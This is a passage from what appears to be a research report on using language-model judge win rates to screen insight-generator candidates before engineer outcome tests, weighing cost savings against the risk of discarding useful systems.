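A win rate can help a developer discard poor candidates even when it is too weak to prove usefulness. In the Insights Generator study, four simple generators that relied on statistics or a single call to a language model won none of their 48 rounds against the full system. Most developers would probably reject those generators without asking engineers to confirm the result.

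Outcome tests also take a lot of engineers' time. The spreadsheet experiment compared two reports and took up to 18 hours of work (12 engineers at up to 1.5 hours each). Testing reports from five systems with six engineers each would take up to 45 hours, and every new version would need a fresh test. A judge model can reduce the number of candidates before an outcome test.

Mistakes in screening by win rate go unnoticed because nobody tests the candidates it removes. A developer who kept only the systems with high win rates would have dropped RLM, although the coding agent did about as well with RLM's reports as with those of CC Subagents. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) also reports that a judge with good average agreement can choose badly among several candidates. Comparing answers in pairs helped considerably when there were two to choose from, but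 was not always the best method with four.

Screening is therefore safer when the developer removes only the clear losers and lets several candidates through to the outcome test. Including one randomly chosen rejected candidate in each test would show over time whether the judge is discarding useful generators. If rejected candidates regularly do as well as the ones that passed, the developer should stop using that judge to screen.
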